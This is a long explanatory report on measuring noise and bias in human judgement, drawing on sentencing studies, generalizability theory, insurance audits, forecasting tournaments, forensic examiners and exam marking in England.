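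Kahneman and colleagues also report that the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differ by 3.5 years on average. If sentences followed a bell curve, the average gap would be about 1.13 times the standard deviation, or 3.8 years for system noise of 3.4 and 4.9 years for system noise of 4.3. The reported gap fits the book's figure of 3.4 better, though sentences don't follow a bell curve closely enough to settle which figure is right. On either set of numbers, system noise is at least about half the average sentence, and pattern noise is at least as large as level noise.

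Each judge saw each case once, so the study could not show how much of the system noise was occasion noise. The system noise it measured still includes occasion noise, because any effect of a judge's mood on the sentence for case 9 is part of the scatter between judges on that case. Clancy and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken, as far as system noise is concerned, in concluding that their figures probably understate the real disparity because they leave out each judge's instability over time.

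Its results do allow a rough upper limit on how much pattern noise comes from passing moods. Sixteen cases give fifteen independent comparisons, such as robbery against fraud or long record against none. If pattern noise came only from moods, each comparison would account for about the same share of the 34 percentage points, or 2.3 points. But differences in how judges weighed robbery against fraud accounted for 11.7 points, and differences over the offender's record for 4.8. Some judges evidently think white-collar crime much more serious than other judges do, and they think so consistently across cases. Clancy and colleagues list six of the comparisons, which together account for 22.8 points. The other nine share 11.2 points, or about 1.2 each. If moods explained all of those nine, they would account for about 19 of the 34 points across all fifteen comparisons, and at least 15 points would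 be stable pattern noise.

Critics of this kind of study fairly object that seven facts are far fewer than a judge has in court, and that judges may disagree because they imagine the missing details differently. Clancy and colleagues replied that, according to earlier research, people who sentence or grant parole rely on only about five factors anyway, and they asked readers to treat their figures as indications.

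Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, took the objection more seriously and used an existing exam as a noise audit. In this Polish exam for early-career judges, 232 candidates had 390 minutes to read the same court file of over 100 pages and write a reasoned sentence, with their careers partly depending on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 percent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine. Inattention can't explain this variation. But because every candidate sentenced the same offender, the exam shows only the total scatter on one case. It can't separate candidates who are generally severe from those who were severe only towards this defendant. Separating them requires several cases per judge, and it was practical to collect sixteen verdicts from each American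 judge in a single sitting because those cases contained so little detail.

### Generalizability theory

Researchers in educational measurement had been dividing up rating error in this way for decades. The psychologist Lee Cronbach, with Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser, published the first article on *generalizability theory* in 1963. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) extended it to measurements with two sources of error, such as the rater and the task. According to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), most researchers associate the theory's beginning with a 1972 monograph by Cronbach, Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Rajaratnam.

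Classical test theory, the older approach, treats a score as a true score plus a single lump of error. Cronbach and his colleagues objected that the lump has several sources. A pupil's mark depends on which test the pupil took, on which day, and who marked it, and any of these could have been different without making the mark less acceptable. What the school would ideally like to know is the average of all the marks that it would have accepted, which they called the *universe score*. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, set out the simplest version. For case $p$ and rater $i$ (their own example uses people and test forms), the score splits into

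$$X_{pi} = \mu + (\mu_p - \mu) + (\mu_i - \mu) + \text{residual}_{pi},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\mu_p$ the average for the case and $\mu_i$ the average for the rater. This is the same sum as in the essay example. The variance of the rater term is level noise squared and the variance of the residual is pattern noise squared. Shavelson and Webb note that with one observation per cell the residual mixes the interaction of case and rater with all other error, so it contains both stable pattern noise and occasion noise.

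| *Noise* | Generalizability theory |
|---|---|
| Real differences between cases | Universe-score variance |
| Level noise squared | Rater variance |
| Pattern noise squared | Case-by-rater interaction plus residual |
| System noise squared | Absolute error variance, for one rater |
| Bias shared by all judges | No counterpart |

The theory also distinguishes two uses of a score. When one teacher marks everyone and only the ranking matters, the *relative* error is pattern noise alone. When the school compares each mark with a fixed cut-off, the *absolute* error also includes level noise. Each type of error has its own coefficient, the share of variance that reflects real differences. In an example from *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), training slides from the American measurement organisation NCME, the variance between people is 0.25, the relative error variance is 0.09 and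 the absolute error variance is 0.12. The coefficient is therefore 0.25/0.34 = 0.74 for ranking people and 0.25/0.37 = 0.68 for judging them against a standard.

In the essay example, the figures of 0.67 for level noise squared and 0.67 for pattern noise squared describe only those three teachers and three essays. Estimating the noise among all the teachers who might have marked requires a correction, because pattern noise also affects a teacher's average over three essays. Shavelson and Webb's formulas from generalizability theory make that correction and give 0.5 for level noise squared and 1.5 for pattern noise squared, so most of the noise in this small example is probably pattern noise. The correction makes little difference in the sentencing study, where each judge's average rests on sixteen cases. It changes level noise from 2.7 to 2.5 years and pattern noise from 3.4 to 3.5, which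 still doesn't match the figure of 2.4 years for each in *Noise*.

An organisation can also use the formulas to decide where to spend its money. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each spoke to twenty survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored every interview for signs of anxiety. The differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. Raters differed little, either in severity (0.21) or in their response to particular survivors (0.27). But the variance for the interaction between interviewer and survivor was 1.82, almost as large as that between survivors, which means that the two interviewers got different responses from the same people. Someone who checked only the raters would have missed this. With one interviewer and one rater, the coefficient for ranking survivors is 0.33. A second rater would raise it to 0.40, and a second interviewer to 0.48.

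Shavelson and Webb call the estimates of these variances the Achilles heel of generalizability theory, because they are unstable at the usual sample sizes. The quantity from which level noise is estimated has a standard error of nearly half its value with ten examiners, and about a tenth with 208 judges. An estimate can even be negative, though a true variance cannot, and Cronbach and colleagues recommended replacing negative estimates with zero. An exam board that audits ten examiners can fairly conclude that its marking is noisy, but it should be wary of concluding that most of the noise comes from differences in severity.

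Doherty and colleagues regret that the book passed over a research tradition that had measured inconsistency and disagreement for nearly seven decades. The reviewer Erik Gahner finds it odd that the book presents noise as a barely recognised problem while summarising decades of research on it. These complaints are fair about the mathematics, which is older than the book's vocabulary. Even the split between stable pattern noise and occasion noise was available to anyone who treated the occasion as another source of error, as Cronbach and colleagues did with test sessions.

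The newer terms connect noise to bias. A universe score is the average of all acceptable ratings, so it includes any bias that the raters share, and the coefficient can be close to 1 despite that bias. The error equation has a separate term for it. The newer terms also put noise in units that people care about. A head teacher may not know what to do with a coefficient of 0.68, but will understand that two markers typically differ by eight marks on the same script. He or she can then compare that with an earlier written guess of two marks, a step that generalizability theory does not include.

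The older theory compares the noise with the real differences among the cases, which an audit can fail to do. Noise of one mark matters little if essays deserve marks from 2 to 9, but it is a serious problem if they all deserve a 5 or a 6. A report that gives only the noise index or only the standard deviation does not show how much the cases really differ, so readers cannot tell these situations apart.

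## Evidence on whether noise or bias is larger

There is strong evidence that organisations underestimate their own noise. Whether noise is usually larger than bias is harder to establish, because measuring bias requires knowing the right answers. Researchers also disagree about which errors count as bias, and this affects the result.

### The insurance audits

The most quoted figure is the 55 percent difference between underwriters, where executives had expected 10 percent. Kahneman said in a 2018 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, that the cases in that audit were policies insuring financial firms against fraud. The same company's claims adjusters, who decide what to pay on a claim, had a median difference of 43 percent, according to strategy+business. One senior executive at the company estimated that the underwriters' noise cost hundreds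 of millions of dollars a year, counting both the customers lost through high quotes and the money lost on low ones.

Other published figures don't match these.

| Source | Whom it describes | Difference between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and colleagues, 2016 article | Two financial firms | Averages of 48% (six decisions, from 34% to 62%) and 60% (four decisions, from 46% to 70%) |
| Kahneman's 2018 interview | Two units of one insurer | 50% for underwriters, 58% for claims staff |
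| *Noise*, 2021 | Two units of one insurer | Medians of 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters |

The 2016 article gives the average difference over all pairs of people, while the book gives the difference for the median pair. A few pairs who are very far apart raise the average, so the averages should be somewhat higher than the medians. Each average is five points higher than the book's median if the 60 percent belongs to the underwriters and the 48 percent to the adjusters. The firms may well be the same, because the article's two groups had about 70 and 50 members and the book's underwriters numbered 48. But the article describes two organisations, and in the interview Kahneman gave the claims staff the higher figure, though he may have swapped the two. The published accounts don't settle these questions, but in all of them the differences are at least four times what executives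 expect.

The leaders of an investment firm were similarly surprised when they gave all their analysts the same accounts for one company and asked for a valuation. Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that two analysts' valuations differed by 44 percent on average.

None of these audits included a right answer, so nobody can compute the bias, but we can estimate how large it would have to be to match the noise. If prices followed a bell curve, a median difference of 55 percent would imply a standard deviation of about 58 percent of the average price. If the average quote for a policy were $10,000, the right price would have to be about $4,200 or $15,800 for bias to equal noise. An insurer whose prices were that far off across the board would soon run out of money or customers, so noise is probably the larger error in underwriting. That conclusion relies on what we know about insurance markets,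 not on the audit. It also applies only to the average over all policies, because an insurer can survive while charging far too much for one kind of risk and far too little for another.

In the interview, Kahneman said it was hard to say whether there is more noise or more bias, and that he was certain only that people had overestimated bias "at the expense of noise". Sibony, Sperling-Magro and Fusaro went a little further, arguing that most decisions probably have no obvious directional error. This is weak evidence against bias, because an error that everyone in a firm shares is not obvious to anyone there.

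### The Bias-Information-Noise model

Comparing noise and bias properly requires many judgements whose outcomes later became known. A large set comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people in a team called the Good Judgment Project gave probabilities for hundreds of world events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used these forecasts to split accuracy into the three components of their BIN model. Bias is systematic over- or underestimation. Information is how much a forecaster's predictions move with the outcome. Noise is variation in the predictions that is unrelated to the outcome.

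A coin example illustrates the difference between bias, information and noise. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 0.25. A forecaster who believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time says 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is bias. A forecaster who learns the first toss says 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head. The variation in these predictions is information, because it tracks the outcome. If the forecaster instead learns the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, the predictions are still 0 or 0.5, but their variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

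The usual measure of error here is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. It is the mean squared error for probabilities. Let $P$ be the prediction and $Y$ the outcome. Squaring and averaging their difference gives

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{Var}(Y) - \text{information} + \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2,$$

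where information is the covariance of $P$ and $Y$ (a measure of how far they move together), and noise is the variance of $P$ minus that covariance. The variance of the outcome in the coin game is 0.1875. The five forecasters below all fit the equation:

| What the forecaster does | Predictions | Bias² | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
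| Thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0.36 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Learns the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first | 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.250 |
| Learns two tosses, one of them unrelated, and trusts both | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

The last forecaster knows something useful and still does worse than the one who knows only that the coin is fair.

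This calculation runs into a problem with real forecasts because probabilities stop at 0 and 1, which leaves someone with a strong bias towards 1 little room for noise. Satopää and colleagues therefore suppose that each event has a hidden score, the sum of every signal for and against it, and that the event happens if the score is above zero. Each forecaster has a private and imperfect version of the score, which determines the probability he or she reports. The hidden scale has no ends, so the shift that bias causes in forecasters' scores can vary independently of the spread that noise causes.

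The model has three stated assumptions: the hidden scores follow a bell curve; forecasters in the same group have the same expected bias, information and noise; and different events are independent, with the same underlying chance of happening. Forecasters must also be unaware of their own bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for them and nobody could recover the components from the forecasts. None of these assumptions is exactly true. Still, forecasts of one event had an average correlation of only 0.12 with forecasts of another, and when Satopää and colleagues simulated data that broke the assumptions, the model recovered the true values fairly well.

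### Where the forecasters' gains came from

The project tried three ways of improving forecasts. It randomly assigned some people to a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning and others to teams whose members could debate each other's predictions. It also tracked everyone's accuracy and, each year, put the top 2 percent into elite teams as "superforecasters". Satopää and colleagues compared the groups' forecasts from 30 days before each question closed. Each component's contribution depends on the order in which you change the components, so the researchers averaged over all six orders. The table shows how much the change in each component reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the total gain that came from reducing noise.

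| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 89% |
| Training, for teams | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 82% |
| Teams, without training | 3.7 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 59% |
| Teams, with training | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 45% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 | 51% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0 | 8.1 | 23.5 | 50% |

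Noise reduction made the largest contribution every time. This is most surprising for training, which was designed to reduce bias. The tutorial warned people about overconfidence, looking only for confirming evidence and neglecting base rates (how often events of that kind happen), but it hardly changed the measured bias. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it helped people turn vague hunches like "very likely" into numbers more consistently.

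The superforecasters' results need more caution because they were selected for their accuracy rather than assigned at random, and a very noisy forecaster was very unlikely to be selected. The comparison therefore shows how the best forecasters differ from the rest, but not how much less noisy a forecaster would become by joining them.

In the model, removing all noise would cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by about 50 percent, compared with about 25 percent for removing all bias. On the hidden scale, the untrained individuals overestimated the chance of change, with a bias of 0.46. Squared, that is 0.21, compared with a noise variance of 0.91.

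The most serious objection concerns overconfidence. A forecaster is overconfident if they say 95 percent when 80 is justified, and 5 percent when 20 is justified. Psychologists usually call this a bias, and the tutorial also described it as one. Satopää and colleagues count it as noise, because adding random scatter to well-judged probabilities makes them too extreme in the same way. They reserve "bias" for forecasts that are too high or too low overall. This choice is defensible, but it means that some of the gain they attribute to noise reduction may come from reducing overconfidence. The finding that debiasing training works by reducing noise therefore depends partly on how they define the two terms.

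The BIN definition also differs from Kahneman's in how it treats shared mistakes. Suppose a misleading news story pushes every forecaster too high on one question. A noise audit would show no scatter, and the error equation applied to that question would count the whole error as bias. The BIN model counts the same mistake as noise, provided that other stories push forecasters the other way on other questions, because the shifts are then unrelated to outcomes across the whole set. BIN noise therefore includes more than disagreement between people, which makes it easier for noise to come out larger than bias.

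Satopää and colleagues note that the noise term might include systematic effects that the model leaves out. They tested this with an experiment in which people predicted the moves of simple programs playing a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Some participants saw records with random errors, some saw records in which errors only turned cooperation into betrayal, and some saw about twice as many rounds as the others. The model's estimates matched what the experimenters had changed. This makes a large error of this kind less likely, though the game is much simpler than world politics.

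Sceptics also argue that you can't separate bias from noise in forecasts of one-off events. When Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 70 percent chance of winning in 2016 and she lost, nobody could say whether the forecast was biased, noisy or good. Satopää and colleagues accept this for a single event, but reply that they analyse many events together. They add that if such probabilities were meaningless, some people wouldn't be consistently better at estimating them and training wouldn't help.

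*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, applies the same model to methods of combining forecasts from the same tournament. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained individuals, the reduction in noise lowered the Brier score by 0.07, but added bias and lost information raised it by 0.02, for a net improvement of about 0.05. The added bias again comes from the ends of the scale. If the right answer is 0.95, a forecast can be far too low but only slightly too high, so the average ends up too close to 0.5. Averaging on an unbounded scale and converting back to a probability removed nearly all of this bias. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and a more elaborate statistical method reduced both bias and noise and increased information.

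### Whose bias counts

Economists have compared noise and bias in inflation forecasts and found a less one-sided result. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, analysed about 6,000 forecasts at each of five horizons from a long-running US survey of professional forecasters. Each forecaster answered at least twenty times, so the researchers could estimate how that person usually responds to economic news. They counted as noise any part of a forecast that the person's usual habits and the common news did not explain. Bias was the person's constant lean towards high or low forecasts and any habit of over- or underreacting to news. The rest of the error came from events nobody could have foreseen.

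By this measure, noise and bias each made up roughly a third of the mean squared error for forecasts up to two quarters ahead. For forecasts further ahead, bias was much larger than noise. Part of that difference comes from the method, because a statistical test led Juodis and Kučinskas to include more common factors at the longer horizons, and each added factor leaves less variation to be counted as noise.

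Juodis and Kučinskas treat a forecaster's lasting personal tendencies as bias. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would call differences in these tendencies level noise or stable pattern noise, and would count only what the whole group shares as bias. We can recalculate Juodis and Kučinskas's results using those definitions. For the current quarter, the mean squared error is 3.53 for an individual forecaster and 1.17 for the group's average forecast. The difference, 2.36, is the scatter between forecasters, or system noise squared. They also estimate that only 10 percent of the average forecast's error was predictable, and that part is the shared bias. The figures below are rounded percentages of an individual's mean squared error.

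| Forecast for | Bias, private leans included | Noise, private leans excluded | Shared bias only | All scatter between forecasters | Unforeseeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This quarter | 37 | 33 | 3 | 67 | 30 |
| Next quarter | 31 | 34 | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Two quarters ahead | 34 | 30 | 13 | 50 | 36 |
| Three quarters ahead | 57 | 12 | 16 | 54 | 31 |
| Four quarters ahead | 53 | 17 | 18 | 53 | 30 |

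The recalculation is approximate, since forecasters joined and left the survey over the years. For inflation a year ahead, bias is much larger than noise in the same data if forecasters' lasting individual leans count as bias, but noise is about three times as large as bias if those leans count as noise. Both definitions are valid because, as with the two parole judges, a lasting lean is a bias in the individual and noise in the system.

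The same choice explains an apparent conflict about why averaging helps. Juodis and Kučinskas attribute only 20 to 60 percent of the average forecast's advantage to lower noise, and the rest to lower bias. But much of that lower bias comes from individual forecasters' biases cancelling out, which Kahneman would also call a reduction in noise.

### Experts and known answers

In some professions, researchers can check expert judgements against a known or agreed answer. Joann Elmore and colleagues asked pathologists to diagnose breast biopsies and compared the results with a reference diagnosis. *Progress in Medicine* (2015), a collection of comments by researchers, reports 96 percent agreement on invasive cancer but 48 percent on atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* explains that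 three experienced pathologists made the reference diagnoses for 240 breast biopsy slides by reading every slide independently and then reaching a consensus over several meetings.

An agreement rate doesn't show which way the errors went. On atypia the pathologists erred in both directions, but more often towards the milder diagnosis, so there was some bias as well as noise. A better clue to the relative size of the two comes from pathologists who judged the same biopsies again after six months. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures showing that they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis on 92 percent of invasive cancers, 84 percent of cancers still confined to the milk ducts and 53 percent of cases of atypia. A pathologist with a fixed bias would repeat it. On atypia, the pathologists agreed with themselves hardly more often than with the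 experts, so much of the disagreement must be occasion noise.

This evidence has two limits. The reference is itself a judgement, so if the three experts share a bias, everyone else's measured bias will be wrong by that amount. Atypia also sits in the middle of an ordered scale from benign to invasive, so it can be rated too high or too low, while invasive cancer can only be rated too low.

Fingerprints allow a cleaner test, because researchers can use pairs of prints known to come from the same finger or from different fingers. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the 169 examiners from their 2011 study. In the 2011 study, examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1 percent of comparisons of different fingers. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5 percent of comparisons of the same finger,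 and 85 percent of examiners did so at least once.

About seven months later each examiner judged 25 of the same pairs again, without knowing that they were repeats. They repeated about 89 percent of their declared matches and 90 percent of their exclusions. Most changed verdicts became "inconclusive". None of the four false matches recurred, but 30 percent of the false exclusions did. If false exclusions had occurred at random, only about 9 percent would have recurred, because that was this group's overall rate. So false exclusions were partly stable, because of the examiner, the pair of prints or both. But most of the errors did not recur, which points to occasion noise on borderline prints.

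For a single pair of fingerprints, noise nearly always accounts for more of examiners' error than bias does under the error equation. Suppose 7.5 percent of examiners wrongly rule out a true match, and score each wrong verdict as 1 and each right one as 0. The average error is 0.075, so squared bias is 0.006. The mean squared error is also 0.075, which leaves 0.069 for squared noise. In general, if a share $p$ of experts is wrong, squared bias is $p^2$ and squared noise is $p(1-p)$, so noise is larger whenever fewer than half of them are wrong. Because this follows from the arithmetic of yes-or-no answers, almost any competent profession will look more noisy than biased when its errors are counted this way, and the result is not evidence about how examiners think.

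Over many pairs, the examiners' rate of false exclusions was about 75 times their rate of false matches. A study of palm prints with 226 examiners found the same pattern, with 0.7 percent false matches and 9.5 percent false exclusions. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes this as a preference, found across the studies, for avoiding false identifications. The profession shares this bias, and many people would approve of it because a false match can put an innocent person in prison.

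The lean towards missed matches is weaker among firearms examiners, who judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteers. For bullets, the false match rate was 0.66 percent and the missed match rate was 2.87 percent. For cartridge cases, the rates were 0.93 and 1.87 percent. A small number of examiners made most of the errors, which looks much more like noise between examiners than a bias the whole profession shares.

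Even when the correct answers are known, researchers have to decide how to count "inconclusive" answers, which are neither right nor wrong. In a study of handwriting, 86 examiners judged 3,713 sets of samples by different writers and wrongly attributed 114 of them to the same writer, an error rate of 3.1 percent. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objects that this calculation in effect counts every "inconclusive" as correct. Excluding those answers raises the rate to 3.6 percent. The difference is small here, but an examiner who answers "inconclusive" whenever a match looks likely but uncertain will have few recorded errors despite a strong bias against declaring matches.

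### Performance ratings

Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that only about a quarter of a manager's rating of an employee is related to the employee's performance, and the rest is noise. According to strategy+business, the book's figure for noise is 70 to 80 percent of the variance. A likely source is a 2000 study by the psychologists Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff. They analysed ratings of several thousand managers by their bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and found that the raters' own habits explained more of the variance than the managers' performance did.

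This figure compares noise with real differences between employees, so it doesn't show that noise is larger than bias, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. If every manager inflates every rating by a full point, the variance stays the same. The noise may also include favouritism that varies from manager to manager.

The three-quarters figure does establish that one manager's rating is a poor guide to one employee's performance.

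### Where bias is likely to be larger

Bias tends to be larger where much of the noise has already been removed, for example by taking the median of several judgements. In *Noise in Expectations*, de Silva and Thesmar (2021) studied stock analysts' median earnings forecasts for American companies. They trained statistical models on public data, counted the analysts' predictable errors as bias, and estimated noise separately. They found that noise was about 60 percent of the size of bias. Both grew steeply between one-year and three-year forecasts, and the published version (2024) shows the same pattern.

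Taking the median of several analysts' forecasts removes some of the noise, so this result is only weak evidence about individual analysts. If the 60 percent refers to squared error, and if analysts' noise were independent, then even with a consensus of only two, each analyst alone would be noisier than biased. But their noise isn't fully independent. De Silva and Thesmar found that the consensus became less noisy as more analysts contributed, though some noise remained however many there were.

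Bias also makes up a larger share of error in longer-range forecasts. In the inflation survey, the forecasters' shared bias rose from 3 percent of an individual's error in forecasts for the current quarter to 18 percent in forecasts for a year ahead, because the group reacted too little to news.

Whether noise or bias is larger can vary within one profession, depending on how the organisation uses the judgements. A single underwriter's quote goes straight to the customer, with none of the noise averaged out. A mark averaged across three examiners, or a label decided by a panel vote, is more like the analysts' consensus, where bias makes up more of the remaining error.

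## Marking student work and rating teaching

Most schoolwork has only one marker, so nothing averages out the noise in the mark. Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott measured that noise in 1912. They sent copies of two English papers to American high schools and asked teachers to mark them out of 100. The 142 teachers who replied gave one paper between 64 and 98 and the other between about 50 and the high 90s. According to *What We Know About Grading*, a research review, the teachers also disagreed about which paper was better. Severity alone would lower both marks without changing their order, so the disagreement about order is pattern noise.

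In 1913 Starch and Elliott repeated the exercise with a geometry paper, which received marks from 28 to over 90, and then with a history paper. Teachers disagreed more about the mathematics than about the English, and most about the history. Starch and Elliott concluded that the variability came from "the examiner and method of examination", not the subject.

Almost a century later, Brimi's *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (2011) repeated the 1912 study with English teachers in a single school district. The teachers had all trained in the same scheme for assessing writing, but their scores for the same paper ranged from 50 to 96.

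A range exaggerates how far apart markers usually are, because it depends only on the two most extreme marks. If marks follow a bell curve, the 34-point range among Starch and Elliott's 142 teachers corresponds to a standard deviation of six or seven points, and Brimi's 46-point range to one of a little under ten. Spreads of that size are still enough to move a typical paper by a whole letter grade.

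### Why readers of the same essay disagree

In 1961 Paul Diederich and his colleagues at the Educational Testing Service in the United States studied why markers disagree. They had 53 readers from six occupations, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, sort 300 essays by first-year college students into nine piles. The readers got no criteria, so they used their own ideas of good writing. More than nine in ten essays ended up in at least seven different piles, and the typical correlation between two readers was only 0.31.

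*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) attributed more than half the variability in grades to random variation or readers' individual preferences. In this report's terms, the first is mostly occasion noise and the second is stable pattern noise. The preferences fell into a few recognisable types, with some readers caring most about ideas, for instance, and others about spelling and punctuation. To bring out the causes of disagreement, the study used readers from different fields, including law and English teaching, and gave them no marking criteria. It therefore overstates the noise an exam board would have, since a board would not treat lawyers and English teachers as interchangeable examiners.

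Pattern noise also shows up among people who do the same job. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 30 assessors marked two answers to the same exam question, one stronger on reasoning and the other on correctness. Twelve gave the first answer the higher mark, thirteen gave the second the higher mark, and five scored the two equally. Correcting the marks for each assessor's severity would not change any of those preferences.

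At King's College London, Messer and colleagues paid 28 students, from third-year undergraduates to PhD candidates, to grade first-year Java projects that simulated predators and prey. Each of seven groups of four graded 40 projects, using the course's rubric and letter grades from F to A++. The graders judged correctness, elegance, readability and documentation separately.

The graders agreed very little. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.22 for correctness and less than 0.1 for each of the other three qualities. A second measure, Gwet's AC2, averaged about 0.6. The two measures differ so much because most projects earned high grades, with only about a tenth below B−. Alpha compares the disagreement with the spread of grades in the whole collection, so it drops when the projects are similar in quality, while AC2 is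 much less sensitive to this. The low alphas therefore mean that the graders were poor at telling these particular projects apart, partly because the projects were similar in quality.

Four graders gave one programming project a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. Two marked it down because one of the program's three windows did nothing, while the other two gave more weight to the difficult extra features that the students had attempted. Another project received grades from F to A+, but the experiment itself caused some of this gap. Preparing the files for release had introduced a fault that stopped the program from running, and some graders had apparently not followed the instructions for repairing it.

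Messer and colleagues also included one project from the first batch in the second, to see whether graders agreed with themselves. Of the 22 who didn't notice, only one gave the same four grades both times. On average, a grader's two correctness grades were 1.79 steps apart, where a step is the distance from B to B+. The averages for the other qualities were between 1.25 and 1.57. The totals behind these averages are whole numbers of steps only if all 28 graders are counted, so the averages must include the six who recognised the project. One of those six had changed both sets of grades to F, suspecting plagiarism, and so counted as perfectly consistent. Occasion noise among the graders who didn't recognise the project was probably a little larger than these averages. In interviews, 24 of the 28 said that they had graded consistently.

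Twenty-one of the graders had never graded before. Those with a year or more of experience were more consistent with themselves, but experience made little difference to how well graders agreed with one another. This makes sense if practice makes a person's standards steadier without bringing them closer to anyone else's, which would turn occasion noise into stable pattern noise.

### Exam marking in England

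Professional examiners work under much tighter control. In summer 2025, students in England wrote more than 17 million scripts for GCSEs, taken mostly at 16, and for AS and A levels, taken mostly at 17 and 18. Marking them took around 73,000 examiner contracts, according to the exams regulator, Ofqual (2025). Most examiners are current or former teachers, with 20 years of teaching experience on average (*How GCSE and A Level marking works*, 2026).

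The exam boards check their examiners by *seeding*. Senior examiners agree a "definitive" mark for each of a set of real answers, and the boards mix these answers into each examiner's on-screen queue, typically about one answer in twenty. The examiner can't tell which ones they are. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marks from summer 2017, nearly all of them given to seeded answers.

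This amounts to a noise audit with an answer key. For each question, the average difference from the definitive mark measures the examiners' shared bias, and the standard deviation of the differences measures their noise. In physics, the average difference was at most about 2 percent of the maximum mark for all but one paper, and the standard deviation was at most about 4 percent. As with the pathologists' reference diagnoses, these figures do not measure any bias in the definitive marks.

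Rhead and colleagues estimated the noise in a whole paper by adding up the variances of its questions. This is valid if the errors on different questions are independent, and they roughly are, because the boards usually send each question on a script to a different examiner. For example, if a paper has ten questions worth ten marks each, with noise of one mark on every question, and ten examiners mark one question each, the noise in the total is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2 marks out of 100. If one examiner marks the whole script, and half the variance on each question comes from differences in examiners' general severity, the noise is 7.4 marks, because that part of the error goes in the same direction on every question. Splitting up the script therefore more than halves the noise in the total, though it doesn't make examiners agree more about any one answer.

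Noise matters to a candidate when it changes the grade. Suppose a grade covers ten marks, from 45 to 54, and examiners are unbiased but have noise of three marks. A script with a definitive mark of 50 has a 90 percent chance of getting the right grade. If the grade covers only five marks, from 50 to 54, a script in the middle, at 52, has a 60 percent chance, even though the marking is just as good. Rhead and colleagues made this calculation for every mark and weighted the results by the number of candidates who got each mark.

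| Subject | Chance of receiving the definitive grade |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96% |
| Economics | 74% |
| History | 56% |
| English language and literature | 52% |

The first and last figures are the extremes that Rhead and colleagues report for whole qualifications. Dennis Sherwood, a consultant and critic of the exam system, read the middle two from their chart in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*. In every qualification, the chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was above 95 percent. Mathematics questions are mostly short and have a correct answer, so an examiner has little to decide. The 1913 geometry teachers had to decide for themselves how many marks a half-right proof deserved, so the contrast fits Starch and Elliott's conclusion that the method of examination matters more than the subject.

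Sherwood weighted each subject by its number of candidates and concluded that about one grade in four is wrong. According to Tes' *Need to know* (2018), Ofqual objected that the definitive mark is a research construct and that other marks can be legitimate. If the senior examiner gives an essay 18 out of 25, for example, 17 or 19 might also be justified. Sherwood argues that the candidate's grade still depends on which examiner marks the script.

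Ofqual is right that an examiner who gives 17 has not necessarily made a mistake. The variability is still noise, because nobody wants the grade to depend on who marked the work. One in four probably understates that dependence, which is what worries Sherwood, because the figures come from comparing an ordinary examiner with the definitive mark. Two ordinary examiners can both differ from that mark, so they agree with each other less often than either agrees with it. In the example with the five-mark grade, each has a 60 percent chance of giving the definitive grade, but they have only a 44 percent chance of giving the same grade as each other.

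The seeds may not be typical answers either. The figures overstate the noise in ordinary marking if boards pick awkward answers to test examiners' understanding, and understate it if examiners remember seeds they have seen before.

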